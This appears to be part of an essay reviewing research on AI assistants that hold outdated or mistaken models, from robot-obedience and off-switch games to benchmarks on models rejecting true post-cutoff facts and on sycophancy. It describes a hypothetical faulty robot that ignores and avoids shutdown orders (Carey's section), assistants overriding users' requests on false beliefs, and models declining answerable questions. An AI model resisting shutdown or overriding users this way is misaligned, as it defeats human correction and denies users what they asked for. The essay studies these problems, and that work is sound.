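*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns what a human cares about from a series of her orders, some of them mistaken. On each round, the robot can follow the order or do something it thinks she would like better. Its *obedience* is the probability that it follows the order. Its *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it earns for her, on average, compared with following the order. The extra reward is zero whenever the robot obeys, so it can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

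"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model, choosing the best action given everything it has learned, never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one. Following the order is always one of the robot's options, and a robot that estimates correctly will reject it only for something with a higher expected value. Such a robot obeys every order only if the human never makes a mistake.

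In the simulations, the robot chose among 10 actions in each round, each with 10 features. (For a train, the features might be the price, the journey time and the number of changes.) The simulated human usually ordered a good action but not always the best one. As the robot learned how much she cared about each feature, it earned more than an obedient robot and followed fewer of her orders, eventually only the best ones. The more erratic the human was, the larger the robot's eventual advantage, but the longer it took to learn.

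When the robot's model left out some of the features the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have. Its advantage could even become negative, meaning it would have done better simply to obey. Suppose a traveller in a wheelchair always picks stations with step-free access, but her assistant knows only about price and journey time. Her choices look like small mistakes to the assistant, so it replaces them with cheaper or faster trips that may lack step-free access. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than a correct model would have, but it still reached the maximum advantage in the end. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of a richer model, and that robots should err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable.

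The theorem therefore justifies an assistant's disobedience only if its model is correct, and an assistant with a false belief has a wrong model. As far as it can tell, a robot whose model is missing features has the same reasons to disobey as a robot whose model has the right ones.

### A train on a line that the assistant thinks is closed

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book her on the 9:15 train on a coastal line. The line closed in the spring and has since reopened, but the assistant believes it is still closed. To infer what she wants, the assistant has to explain her request. She may be misinformed, in which case she probably wants to reach the town at the end of the line, and a bus would do. She may have an odd preference, such as collecting tickets for discontinued trains, or the assistant may be wrong about the line.

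These explanations have invented prior weights of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.10, which reflect how likely each was before she asked. If all three would lead to her request equally often, the probability of each after the request is its weight divided by the sum of the three weights.

| Explanation | Prior weight | If the assistant ignores its own error | If it includes its own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is misinformed | 0.05 | 83% | 31% |
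| The user has an odd preference | 0.01 | 17% | 6% |
| The assistant is wrong about the line | 0.10 | not considered | 63% |

An assistant that ignores the possibility that it is wrong is 83% sure that she is misinformed, which is above the 80% threshold for contradicting a user in the earlier example. It may book the bus, believing that this serves her real goal. If it allows for the possibility that it is wrong, the most likely explanation of the same request is that the train is running, and it should check a current timetable.

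More evidence helps only if the assistant considers that it might be wrong. Say the user adds that she took this train yesterday, a remark that is 50 times as likely if the line is open. An assistant that considers its own error raises the probability that it is wrong from 63% to 99%. An assistant that ignores this possibility keeps the probability at zero, because 50 times zero is zero, and remains 83% sure that she is misinformed. The second assistant has a *misspecified model*, one that leaves out the true possibility, so no amount of evidence can lead the assistant to the truth.

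The result depends heavily on the weight of 0.10. If the line closed decades ago and is now a cycle path, a weight of 0.001 might be fairer, and "misinformed" would be the best first guess. But even with that small weight, the assistant can recover if it is wrong. The probability it assigns to its own error would start below 2%, rise to 45% after her remark, and reach 98% after a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength, such as a photo of the departure board.

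### The mirror case: when the user is wrong

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) addresses the opposite case, in which the person makes the mistakes. A program that assumes people always choose well will misread those who don't, and may conclude, for instance, that a smoker who wants to quit prefers smoking. The paper's program compares combinations of preferences, beliefs and weaknesses, such as giving in to temptation, by how well each combination predicts what the person did.

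In one example, someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is closed. He may have been avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the short route, or he may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. His route suggests that he likes noodles if he was convinced the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if he knew it was closed. When 71 people wrote their own explanations of this walk or a similar one, their three most common types of explanation were also the program's top three.

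This improves on assuming that the user is always right about the world, and an assistant needs something like it to help people who are mistaken. But the program depends on a correct map, just as the household robot depended on its record of where the cup was. In the train example, "the user is misinformed" is the kind of explanation that Evans and colleagues added. It helps the assistant understand mistaken users, but it also lets the assistant dismiss users who are right.

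Users can also correct their own mistakes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer what someone wants while she is still learning how to get it. They prove guarantees for some methods and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

### Small errors, large misreadings

False beliefs vary greatly in how much they distort the inferred goal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies programs that infer preferences from behaviour. It finds that a very mild error in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also considers errors about the world, and finds that many such methods are not robust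 when the program is wrong about what an action leads to. The train assistant makes this kind of error when it thinks that going to the station leads nowhere.

These results show what can happen, but many errors turn out to be harmless. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, test what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger bag will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

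Outdated information can cause the same mistake. Suppose an express bus stopped running last month, so a user takes the slow train. An assistant whose timetable still lists the bus will conclude that she prefers slow journeys. Her choice looks normal, so the assistant has no reason to check whether the timetable is current.

Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in small grid worlds containing patches of lava, with five kinds of mismatch between the options the human had and those the robot thought she had. They measured loss as how much worse the robot did for her than it would have done with the right list of options. The median loss was zero for all five kinds. The average loss was at most 0.23 for four of them but 2.06 for the fifth, where the largest single loss was 24.7. In the fifth kind, the best option existed only on the robot's list and the human had options the robot didn't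 know about, so her choice could be the worst item on the robot's list. In one case she chose the less bad of two poor routes. The robot assumed she could have taken shorter routes with less lava, and concluded that she liked long routes and lava.

They suggest that a robot should assume too many options rather than too few, which makes this worst case less likely. That seems sensible as a general policy, but it does not help with the peanuts or the bus, where the robot already assumed too many options.

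### Errors that uncertainty does not cover

In the off-switch game the robot is uncertain about what the human wants, and that uncertainty is what makes it wait. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that the robot's mistake may lie somewhere else. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing exactly what she values.)

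Carey's robot serves one of two kinds of human, equally common, and doesn't know which. A risky path is worth +2 to the first kind and −50 to the second, while a safe path is worth +1 to both. But in one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot calculates that the risky path is worth +54 to the second kind. This faulty robot is properly uncertain about which kind of human it serves, but the uncertainty makes no difference because it calculates that the risky path is best for both. If the human orders it to shut down, it treats the order as a mistake, since by its calculations neither kind would have reason to give it, and carries on. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the human is of the second kind. These cases lower the human's expected payoff by 2.5, more than all the other cases can add, so no orders she could give would make playing better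 for her than not playing.

Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order solves the problem unless the robot can avoid the situations in which she can give one, in which case the faulty robot avoids them. A large reward for shutting down makes the healthy robots shut down too. A reward just large enough to make the robot indifferent works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, and fails if it leaves the robot slightly better off. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown mechanism that works even if the rest of the program is wrong.

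*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly ranks the parts of the agent's objective, so that safety requirements limit what it may do before the task is considered. The equivalent for an everyday assistant is a rule that it stops when the user says "stop", whatever it thinks of the user's reasons. This rule is easy to implement and does not depend on what the assistant believes about the world.

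It also covers only users who know there is something to stop. The user who asked for the 9:15 may not find out about the bus until she is standing on the platform. *Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that together ensure that a CIRL-type robot respects a shutdown request, one of which is that the robot knows what the human has observed. The train assistant doesn't meet this condition, because it doesn't know what the user saw on today's departure board.

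### Noticing that no explanation fits

An assistant that can't rule out that its model is wrong can still watch for signs of error. Freedman and colleagues describe the clearest sign, which is a person choosing something the robot believed impossible. The robot's model must then be wrong, and it should fall back on some safe behaviour. The request for the 9:15 looks like such a case, but the assistant can explain it by assuming that the user is misinformed. So it needs some way to judge whether its explanations are good enough.

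Milli and colleagues propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order had it been the first. Their robot infers the preferences under which the orders so far are most probable, and after a single order, some set of preferences nearly always makes that order the best choice. The robot should therefore follow almost every first order. If it would have refused a noticeable share of the ten, its model probably leaves out something the human cares about, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test improved the results of robots with missing features and did no harm to the others.

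Carey shows how a wrong model can pass a test of this kind. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. The human always picks the good one, and the robot predicts her choices perfectly. After the trial period it takes over and picks the bad one every time. Similarly, an assistant whose timetable merges the fast and slow trains into one service would see the user choose "the train to the coast" ten times out of ten, conclude that it understood her, and then book the slow one.

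Another approach measures how well the best available explanation fits. Ordinary Bayesian inference compares explanations only with one another. Suppose a robot has two equally likely explanations for a push from its user. A typical push would have a 1 in 10 chance under either, but this one had a 4 in 10,000 chance under the first and a 1 in 10,000 chance under the second. The robot becomes 80% sure of the first explanation, even though both fit badly. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot also estimate *situational confidence*, which is high when the person behaves much as some explanation predicts and low when her behaviour looks random under all of them.

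In a test of this idea, twelve people guided a robot arm by hand while it carried a cup. The robot could represent three things that people might care about: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right explanation. When they kept it away from their own bodies, a preference the robot could not represent, its confidence in every explanation was low, as it should have been.

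The method sometimes failed from a different starting position. Some routes that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that the person was protecting the laptop. "The user is misinformed" can fit the train request in the same way, as a wrong explanation that predicts what she did well enough to seem right. Demonstrations that took other routes made the robot less sure, so it helps if the evidence is varied as well as plentiful.

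In another study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it while it was moving. One version of the robot learned from every push, while a second largely ignored pushes that its model could not explain. When people were correcting something outside the model, the second version ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour. When the correction was within the model, the two versions did not differ significantly. Participants also reported that the second version made fewer unwanted changes to other parts of the task.

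Bobu and colleagues suggest responding to low confidence by either stopping to ask or discarding the input and carrying on. Discarding the input makes sense for the arm, which would otherwise learn something false from the push. But an assistant with outdated information should look the matter up or ask rather than discard the input, because the input it can't explain may be the correction it needs.

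An assistant that serves many people could look across their requests for signs that its model is wrong. If it expects one traveller in twenty to be misinformed about closures, and half of those heading for the coast ask for the same "closed" line, the line is probably open. But it would have to compare the requests with its original estimate of how many travellers are misinformed. If it raised that estimate with each request, it would repeat the mistake of Elga's horse-race judge.

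### From robots to language models

The robots in these games keep a list of possible goals with a probability for each, and they choose the action with the highest expected value, so their uncertainty determines what they do. Language models have no such list for a developer to inspect and aren't built to choose actions this way. A language model can express doubt about the coastal line in one sentence and book the bus in the next. The off-switch theorem therefore doesn't predict that a model that writes "I may be wrong" will wait for approval.

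A language model differs from Bobu and colleagues' robot, which could not represent the distance to a person's body at all. The model's training data includes plenty about training cutoffs and reopened railway lines, and it can answer yes if someone asks whether its information might be out of date. It is more likely to give this explanation too little weight, or not to consider it before acting. That is easier to fix, because a reminder in the instructions might be enough. Until it is fixed, though, the result can be much the same, since an assistant that gives its own error a weight of 0.001 will treat the first request for the 9:15 almost exactly as if the weight were zero.

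The games also simplify the human. In most of them, asking her takes no effort and she knows what she wants. When she can err, her errors follow a simple pattern. The experiments are small, with simulated humans, grid worlds, or a dozen people and one robot arm. One larger example is Assistance Zero, a system that, according to *The Oversight Game* (2025), has helped players in the video game Minecraft while considering more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. But Minecraft is still a game with fixed rules, and handling many possible goals is a different problem from having an outdated timetable.

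The prediction that carries over best is that an assistant allowing for its own error should respond to the strength of the evidence. Testers can check this without looking inside the model. If the user only says that the coastal line is open, the assistant should become less sure that the line is closed. If she shows it a ticket from yesterday, it should become much less sure. If it reacts the same way to both, it is either ignoring her or giving in to her.

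## Tests of models: rejecting true statements because of old or false knowledge

A test for false corrections needs true statements that the model may reject. Facts that changed after the training cutoff are a good source, because the model learned the old version when it was still true.

### Claims that became true after the cutoff

Walters and colleagues tested models on 225 facts of this kind, covering drug-label changes, company results, transfers of athletes (including Silva's), deaths and changes of senior executives. Every change took effect after 16 February 2026, the latest cutoff reported for any of the models. For each fact, the researchers wrote one claim with the current value and one with the outdated value. They told the model the date and asked whether the claim was accurate, and the model could reply that it was unable to verify it. Without the current claims, a model that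 rejected everything would get a perfect score.

They first ran GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its own web search. They then gave Luna and six configurations of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) a fixed list of ten search results for each fact, which always included a page with the right answer.

| | Claims judged correctly, no search | Claims judged correctly, with search | Searches in which the model opened no page |
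|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own search | 56% | 98% | 54% |
| Luna | 55% | 90% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 54% | 94% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51% | 93% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52% | 92% | 8% |
| gemma-4-31b | 46% | 77% | 65% |
| gemma-4-31b, with reasoning | 48% | 78% | 57% |
| qwen3-8b | 58% | 85% | 76% |

With the fixed results, searching raised accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points. Without search, the models scored close to 50%, which does not suggest that they consistently relied on old facts. A model that did would accept the outdated claim and reject the current one, scoring close to zero. A model that accepted every claim, or rejected every claim, would score 50%.

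The percentages exclude claims on which a model declined to give a verdict. Without search, Luna gave 337 verdicts in the fixed-results study and GLM-5.3-Flash gave only 194. Both were right just over half the time, so GLM's greater caution did not make its verdicts more accurate.

Since accuracy combines both kinds of mistake, it doesn't show how often a model rejected a current claim. Walters and colleagues count "wrong rejections" but don't define the term. It may cover only current claims that a model called inaccurate, or it may also include true statements that a model said a named source did not support. In their comparison of failures across models, the configurations with fixed results made wrong rejections in 168 of 372 cases (45%) where Luna had made one using its own search, compared with 400 of 2,268 (18%) where it had not. This suggests that different models fail on the same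 prompts, which would make asking a second assistant a weak way to check the first. The figures are not a general rate of false correction.

The study also had no real users. Each claim came alone, with a direct request to check it, whereas the quiz writer mentions the transfer while asking for something else and could say where she read about it. In a check without search, Luna endorsed false claims 17.5 percentage points less often when it had to end with a fixed verdict line than when it answered in free prose. So in an ordinary conversation Luna might accept more outdated claims. It would reject fewer current claims if free prose makes it more agreeable, but more if free prose makes it rely more on memory.

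### Searching without reading

Outdated answers were more common when a model relied on snippets, the short extracts under each search result. Across all fixed-results runs, 6.4% of answers were outdated when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. For sports questions put to the open-weight models, the figures were 20.2% and 2.1%. Snippets are unreliable for transfers because they mix old news with new. Among the 47 athletes, the current club appeared in the snippets for 34 and the old club for 33.

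In one case, the researchers asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had become chief executive five months earlier. If a user had named Lores, Luna might well have wrongly corrected them and linked to PayPal's site as evidence.

That link would have supported the mistake, but many such links do not. When models gave an outdated answer to an open question and cited a source for it, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases. For current answers, this happened in 6 of 694 cases. So if a correction is outdated, a user who doubts it has a good chance of finding out by reading the page that the assistant cites.

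Giving the models the right page directly helped a lot. Of 50 outdated sports claims, gemma-4-31b accepted 14 when it had to find the page among the search results and none when the page was in its prompt. For qwen3-8b, the number fell only from 16 to 8 out of 49. Without any evidence, qwen3-8b had accepted only one of the 50, so searching made it worse on these claims. But it may have been rejecting almost everything when it had no evidence, which would have counted as correct here because all 50 claims were outdated.

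A model can also lose track of the question while it reads. When the task was to find one outdated line among the true ones in a short fact sheet, repeating the question after each page corrected 41 of 157 failures.

### Why the old fact can survive the new one

A language model processes text in layers. A method called the logit lens estimates, after each layer, the model's probability for each possible next word. Walters and colleagues used it, along with a newer variant, to look inside three open-weight models when an old club and a new one were competing answers.

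Each prompt contained a short fact sheet giving the athlete's old club, followed by a question about which club he played for. A second version added his current Wikipedia page. For the footballer Anthony Gordon, adding the page raised qwen3-8b's score for Barcelona, his new club, by 15.6 at one late layer and lowered its score for Newcastle United by 6.0, and the model answered Barcelona.

When a model failed, the page still raised the new club's score, though by less than when it succeeded. The old club's score differed more between the two outcomes, falling far less in failures. In gemma-4-31b, the page lowered the old club's score by an average of 21.2 in successes and 0.5 in failures, and the 0.5 drop is statistically indistinguishable from no change. When qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b failed, the new club's score was higher for a while, but the old club's score overtook it in the final layers.

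So a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the page, since it may have registered Barcelona and still answered Newcastle. The evidence is limited because gemma-4-31b failed only nine times, and the researchers observed the scores but didn't intervene to test what caused the failures. The fact sheet also stated the old club, so the models were repeating something they had just read as well as something they remembered.

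### Memory against a supplied text

Researchers have mostly studied this kind of conflict by giving a model a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. Early experiments swapped one name for another in an existing passage, and models usually kept their own answers. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that this was because the swaps made the passages incoherent. For example, a passage might call London the capital of the USA and then mention the Washington Monument. When they had ChatGPT write coherent passages instead, models usually adopted the answers in them. GPT-4 kept its own answer only 8.9% of the time when every passage contradicted what it had learned.

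GPT-4 was much more likely to keep its remembered answer when a passage supported it. With one passage for that answer and one against, it kept the answer 65.4% of the time, and with one for and two against, it did so about half the time. A search about Silva puts a model in much the same position. Keeping the remembered answer was often a mistake, since GPT-4 had answered nearly half of the original questions wrongly from memory.

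Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested six leading models of the time on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and altered some of the accompanying documents. The models kept their own answer 4% to 7% of the time when only the document was right, but took the document's answer 31% to 63% of the time when only their memory was right. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) similarly found that models rarely kept a wrong answer from memory when they had a single relevant document with the right one, although what they remembered still influenced the results.

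ClashEval also found that models were less likely to adopt a document's figure the further it was from their own answer, and the more confident they were in that answer. This is sensible protection against a misprint that multiplies a drug dose by ten, but when a large change is real, the same tendency can lead a model to reject a user's accurate report of it.

Newer models still readily accept a single document. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before a question, such as a wrong name for a film's director. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each followed it at least 97% of the time. When the model had first given its own answer, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 84% of the time and DeepSeek V3 only 53%. GPT-5.5 followed it on 95% of the most obscure facts and 71% of the best-known ones. The exact figures deserve some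 caution because they come from one independent researcher's study, mostly about films and books.

If the pattern holds for facts that have changed, models will be slow to update facts like which club a famous player belongs to. This would be less of a problem if the answers models kept were mainly right. But in a version of the test that showed each model its earlier answer, only Llama 4 Maverick changed wrong answers significantly more readily than right ones.

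Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether models mention a conflict between a document and what they already know. They took 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that all five models could reliably answer, and supplied a plausible document supporting a wrong answer. The models mostly adopted the document's answer. Across this test and two older ones, they flagged the conflict in only about a third of responses. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted it more often in their reasoning than in their replies, so a user who saw only the reply would often not learn of it.

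Noting that the document and the model's own information differ would also suit a user who is right, because it shows her the disagreement without telling her she is wrong. But the models that flagged a conflict usually kept their own answer too. That was correct here, since every document was false. If they respond to true documents in the same way, they will often flag the conflict but still wrongly correct the user.

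Most of these experiments do not specify who is making the claim. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) attributed the same kind of statement to either a user or a document, and tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

| | Statement from the user | Statement from a document |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, statement right: model accepts it | 87% | 90% |
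| Model right, statement wrong: model keeps its answer | 41% | 31% |

The models gave slightly less weight to statements from users than to statements from documents, and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant widened this difference for the Llama and Qwen models. They still accepted most correct statements from users, but they also accepted most incorrect ones, which looks more like general compliance than good judgment about when users know better. The test used multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic that the models answered with a single letter, so the models couldn't partly agree and users couldn't explain how they knew.

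### Declining, guessing and denying

A model that has no information about an event can guess or say that it doesn't know. *LLMLagBench* measures how often models decline to answer, using 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025. A typical question asks who was shot outside a New York hotel on a given date. The instructions tell the model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know.

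Models differed widely in how often they declined to answer questions about events after their apparent cutoffs. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, declined 12.6% of the time, compared with 32% for gpt-oss-120b, 77% for Grok 4, and 99% for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models are now old, but the range shows that a training cutoff doesn't force a model to guess. Guessing also did gpt-oss-120b little good. It attempted about two thirds of the questions about events after its cutoff, but averaged only 0.19 out of 2 for agreement with the correct answer.

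A high rate of declining also has a drawback. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after its last detected cutoff, but it also declined 47% of questions about events in the nearly two years before that cutoff, a period it had a fair amount of information about.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* tested six older open-weight models. Llama 2, which had the earliest cutoff, gave more outdated answers and more invented answers than any of the others.

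LLMLagBench asks open questions, which a model can decline to answer or guess at, but it does not give the model a statement to deny. Models are not told that a shooting took place, for example, so they cannot reply that it never happened. ChatGPT made this kind of denial in January 2026, when users asked about the American capture of Venezuela's president. A model that declines an open question might still contradict a user who mentions the same event as a known fact, so the benchmark's refusal rates do not show how often a model would deny a true report.

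A model can reject something true on the basis of very simple reasoning. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a model that treated 29 February 2024 as a date that did not exist, which contributed to it labelling a genuine video as fake. Another model in the same paper looked for outside evidence and, when it found none, treated that as proof that a video was false.

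A model's lack of any record of an event is evidence against a claim only if the model would be expected to have seen reports of the event in training. If a user says that a British prime minister resigned in 2015, a model trained on years of later news should have seen such reports, so their absence counts against her claim. For an event after the cutoff, the model would have no reports whether or not the event took place, so their absence should not change its confidence. The model can truthfully say "I have no record of that" in both cases, but only in the first is it a reason to tell the user she is wrong.

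### Claims that science has withdrawn

Some accepted claims turn out to have been wrong from the start. For example, a model may have learned a finding from a scientific paper that the journal later retracted. A researcher who mentions the retraction is right, but the model may "correct" her with the paper's original conclusion.

Developers might hope to remove such claims from a model directly, which is called unlearning. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried this with 141 claims from 91 papers retracted after 2024. They wrote two sets of questions about each claim, trained the model to forget the answers to one set, and then tested it on both. If the training had removed the claim itself, the model should have failed on both sets.

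In one trial, exact answers from the model OLMo 3 7B fell from 88% to 45% on the questions used in the unlearning, but only from 85% to 78% on the other set. The method had mostly suppressed answers to particular questions without removing the claim. A more aggressive method removed answers to both sets from a Llama 3 model, but also lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 65% to 51%. The starting figures are high partly because the researchers kept questions that OLMo could already answer, so they don't measure what share of retracted claims models generally retain.

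For an assistant that many people already use, looking up a paper's current status is likely to be more dependable than trying to erase the paper from the model's memory. But a lookup has the same problem as with the footballers, because the original paper and everything that cited it are still online alongside the retraction notice.

### Keeping the user's belief apart from the facts

Suppose the quiz writer says, "I believe that Silva plays for Real Madrid. Do I believe that Silva plays for Real Madrid?" The answer is yes, whatever club he plays for. According to Nguyen and Salim's *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026), Suzgun and colleagues reported in 2025 that even capable models answered no to such questions more often when the belief was false than when it was true.

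Nguyen and Salim repeated the test on ten open-weight models with 18 ways of expressing a belief and 1,000 statements, half of them false. The result depended heavily on the phrasing. With "I believe", models were right 28 percentage points more often when the statement was true. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" models were right 14 points more often when the statement was false. A single figure for how well models recognise beliefs would therefore be misleading.

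The main reason seems to be that the models, though able to do the task, tended to check whether the statement was true when the user had asked only whether she believed it. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% consisted mainly of fact-checking. On false statements, that reasoning led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for other reasoning. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false statements from 48% to 81% for "believe" and similar verbs, and telling them to check facts lowered it to 37%.

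A model may be more likely to miss a user's belief when the user is certain of it. When users said they were 0% to 80% confident in a statement, the five largest models usually acknowledged this, even if the statement was false. At 100%, the models' accuracy on false statements dropped by 18 to 48 points.

All the false statements in this test were in fact false. But a model can only check a statement against the information it has, so the same habit should affect a user whose true statement contradicts the model's outdated information. If she says she thinks Silva plays for Real Madrid, the model would check this against its outdated record of Silva at Manchester City, when it should be recording what she thinks. Nobody has shown this directly with facts that changed after the training cutoff, and Nguyen and Salim tested neither the leading closed models nor conversations longer than one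 turn.

If the habit carries over, it does more damage than a strange answer to an unusual question. The assistant booking the 9:15 train has to recognize that the user believes the line is open before it can consider why she believes it. If it replaces her belief with its own, it never compares explanations for her belief, because it doesn't register that anyone thinks the train is running. Because it cannot represent a user who knows better than it does, it cannot learn from her.

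Telling assistants never to check facts could also suppress corrections that users need, as Nguyen and Salim point out. It would probably work better for the assistant to note what the user believes before checking whether it is true. In the quiz writer's case, the assistant would first note that she thinks Silva has moved to Real Madrid, which is a good reason to search for a recent transfer.

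## Tests of models: whether they accept a correction from a user who is right

An assistant that has wrongly contradicted a user can correct itself when she objects. The quiz writer might insist that Silva has moved, or paste in a news report about the transfer. Her objection is *pushback*, whether or not she gives evidence. Researchers imitate this exchange with a two-turn test, in which a model answers a question, a scripted user objects, and the model answers again.

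The test yields two rates, the share of right answers that the model abandons and the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Suppose a model first gets 60 of 100 questions right, then abandons 15 of those answers and fixes 10 of its 40 wrong ones. Both rates are 25%, and its accuracy falls from 60% to 55%.

Most studies of sycophancy report only how often a model abandons a correct answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which follows sycophancy through the stages of a model's training, leaves out changes from wrong to right because they are not clearly errors. This makes sense for a measure of sycophancy, but a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score. SycEval, an older benchmark, counted changes in both directions as sycophancy. According to *PARROT* (2025), SycEval found an overall rate near 58%, and most of the changes were from wrong to right.

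Current models still differ widely in how often they give in to a user who is wrong. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models correct student solutions to engineering problems about trusses, the triangulated frames that hold up roofs and bridges. A simulated student insisted that her work was wrong. On problems the models had solved themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution 1.6% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 50%. The student also said that her professor and the answer key disagreed with her solution, which gave a model some reason to check it again, but not to invent a mistake. Because the student's objection is always mistaken in this part of the test, it doesn't measure how a model treats a user whose objection is right.

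*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that each existing benchmark holds constant what the user says and whether she names an alternative answer. But models respond very differently to the objections "are you sure?", "it's Real Madrid" and a paragraph from an encyclopedia.

### Pressure and evidence

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The questions came from four datasets covering common misconceptions, facts about lesser-known people and places, mathematics problems, and claims to judge true or false.

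When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the user gave the model a short note supporting the right one. The note began either with "Here is a reference note" or with "I think", which presented it as the user's own claim. Changing a wrong answer to the right one after the user supplies evidence is called *valid updating*.

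| Average over four datasets | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers repaired, reference note | Wrong answers repaired, same note as the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models gave in to a bare suggestion more often than they corrected a wrong answer after being given a reference note. But the two rates come from different questions, and the ones a model first gets wrong are probably harder. All four models did worst on the misconceptions, where they corrected only 7% to 17% of their wrong answers after being given the note. One of those notes gives the areas of Nauru and Monaco, and the model must work out which is the smallest country of at least one square mile. Some of these failures may therefore come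 from poor reasoning rather than resistance to correction.

The same note persuaded every model less, on average, when the user presented it as her own claim. For Llama-3.1, most of the drop came from the true-or-false claims, where repairs fell from 79.9% to 56.4%. The user's version did slightly better on the misconceptions. In Li and colleagues' test, models similarly gave less weight to what users said. Some caution is reasonable, because people misremember what they read. But "I think" makes any text sound less certain, so Ma and colleagues' experiment can't show whether the models were responding to the user or to the phrase. Either way, the quiz writer would probably do better to paste the news report than to retell it.

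### When a bare challenge helps

A user who is right often says only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) said this to four open-weight models after they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam, and ARC, a set of school science questions. Each model could write a free reply before choosing again, and Lee varied the reply's maximum length in tokens (words or pieces of words).

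| | Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
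| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

Allowing longer replies greatly increased repairs of wrong answers but had much less effect on how many right answers the Qwen models abandoned. A short limit cuts off most replies before the reasoning is finished, and even at 256 tokens, 83% of Qwen3-4B's replies hit the limit. The user supplied no evidence, so the repairs are not valid updating. They are not blind switching, because a model that always switched at random to one of the other three options would repair only a third of its wrong answers and lose every right one.

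Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how good the first answers were. Let a be the share of questions that the model first answers correctly, k the share of those right answers that it abandons, and c the share of its wrong answers that it repairs. A user who challenges every answer loses ak right answers and gains (1 − a)c, so accuracy rises when (1 − a)c is larger than ak. This rearranges to:

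a < a* = c / (c + k)
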